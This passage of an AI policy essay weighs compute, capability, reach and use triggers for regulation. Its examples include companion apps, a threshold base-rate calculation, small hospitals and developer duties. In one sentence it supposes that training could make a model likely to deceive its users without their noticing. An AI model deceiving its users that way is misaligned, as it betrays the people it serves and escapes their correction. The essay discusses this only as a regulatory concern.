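Convincing role play doesn't require a top model, so companion apps can run on models above or below the compute and index thresholds. The largest apps would probably exceed the reach trigger, but a small app with the same design would not. Incident reports couldn't have helped the first teenager, but they might have helped later ones, since Character.AI didn't end open-ended chats for minors until about a year after the Florida lawsuit.

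People who find fake nude images of themselves can report the app, which might protect others if the authorities can find its operator.

Rules triggered by compute, index scores or spending would have covered the best-known models. But a wide range of researchers and companies using AI tools found most of this year's software flaws, and some of those tools may run on smaller models. Publishing a flaw gives defenders a warning, but not if attackers find it first.

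Only the use trigger clearly applies in any of the five cases, and only in two. The FDA's rules covered the sinus device when the strokes happened, so a rule can apply without preventing harm. Five chosen cases can't show which trigger is best in general. The Hugging Face break-in would reverse the pattern, because triggers based on compute and spending would probably have covered OpenAI beforehand, while those based on reach and use would not.

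### What a compute threshold can justify

A compute threshold can single out a group of models that are more likely to be dangerous. Suppose 20 of 300 general-purpose models could give serious help to attackers, and a compute threshold covers 30 models, including 15 of those 20. Half the covered models are then dangerous, compared with five of the 270 below the threshold, or about 2%.

These numbers would justify making the 30 developers notify a regulator and test their models. Testing all 300 would cost about ten times as much and find only five more harmful models. The rule doesn't have to be very accurate, because the 15 false alarms lead only to some paperwork and tests for companies that can afford them. A ban on releasing any covered model would be much harder to justify, because it would also keep 15 harmless models off the market.

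The same numbers don't justify calling the other 270 models safe, because they include a quarter of the dangerous ones. As developers get the same abilities from less compute, that share will grow unless the threshold falls. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier bill, he warned that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A regulator therefore needs some way to cover models below the threshold, such as the Commission's power to designate them.

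A capability threshold can also be one of two triggers for a rule. A companion study from the Joint Research Centre (2025) recommends expensive safety tests only for models that pass a capability threshold or that companies intend for high-risk domains. The second condition would cover a model built for hospitals even if it fell below the threshold.

### Small deployers who can't inspect a model

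Ball and Ramakrishnan object that use rules make ordinary businesses answer technical questions that would challenge AI researchers, and that some businesses will give up on AI as a result. Their example of a small firm posting a job advertisement is a little unfair to the Texas bill, which by their own account exempted small businesses that only use AI. But the objection applies to any rule that requires a deployer to explain how a model works.

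Many useful duties don't require knowing how a model was trained. The school in Baltimore could have had a guard look at the detector's camera image, and a hospital can check who receives an alert and whether anyone acts on it.

Measuring accuracy is harder for a small organisation. Suppose a hospital has 20 sepsis cases a year and its program catches 60% of such cases on average. By chance alone, the share it catches in a given year could easily range from 40% to 80%, so the hospital could not tell from one year's results whether the program was failing. A provider that pooled data from 50 such hospitals would have 1,000 cases and a margin of error of about three percentage points. The provider should therefore calculate accuracy and share the results, while each hospital reports its cases and keeps a person in charge.

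Exempting small deployers entirely would be risky. In the kidney alert trial, the extra deaths were at the smaller, non-teaching hospitals.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's other point is stronger. If training has made a model likely to deceive its users, the users will rarely notice and can't fix the model. Only the developer can, and a law made up entirely of use rules wouldn't require the developer to do so.

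### Developers who don't control the use

Model developers have the opposite complaint, that it would be unfair to hold them responsible for every result. As the phishing example showed, a company that sells a general-purpose model often can't tell which requests are harmful.

This is a good argument against broad liability but a weak one against duties that don't depend on knowing how the model will be used, such as testing for dangerous abilities, protecting the model from theft, telling customers about known failures and reporting incidents. Lawmakers seem to have accepted this distinction. New York's original law would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped that rule and relies on disclosure and reporting.

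Developers that run the product themselves also have more control than the objection suggests. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 more than halved undesired responses in tests of difficult conversations about self-harm, and X decided who could use Grok to edit photos. A law can require more of a company that runs its own product than of one that only sells access to its model, and even more if the misuse is easy to foresee.
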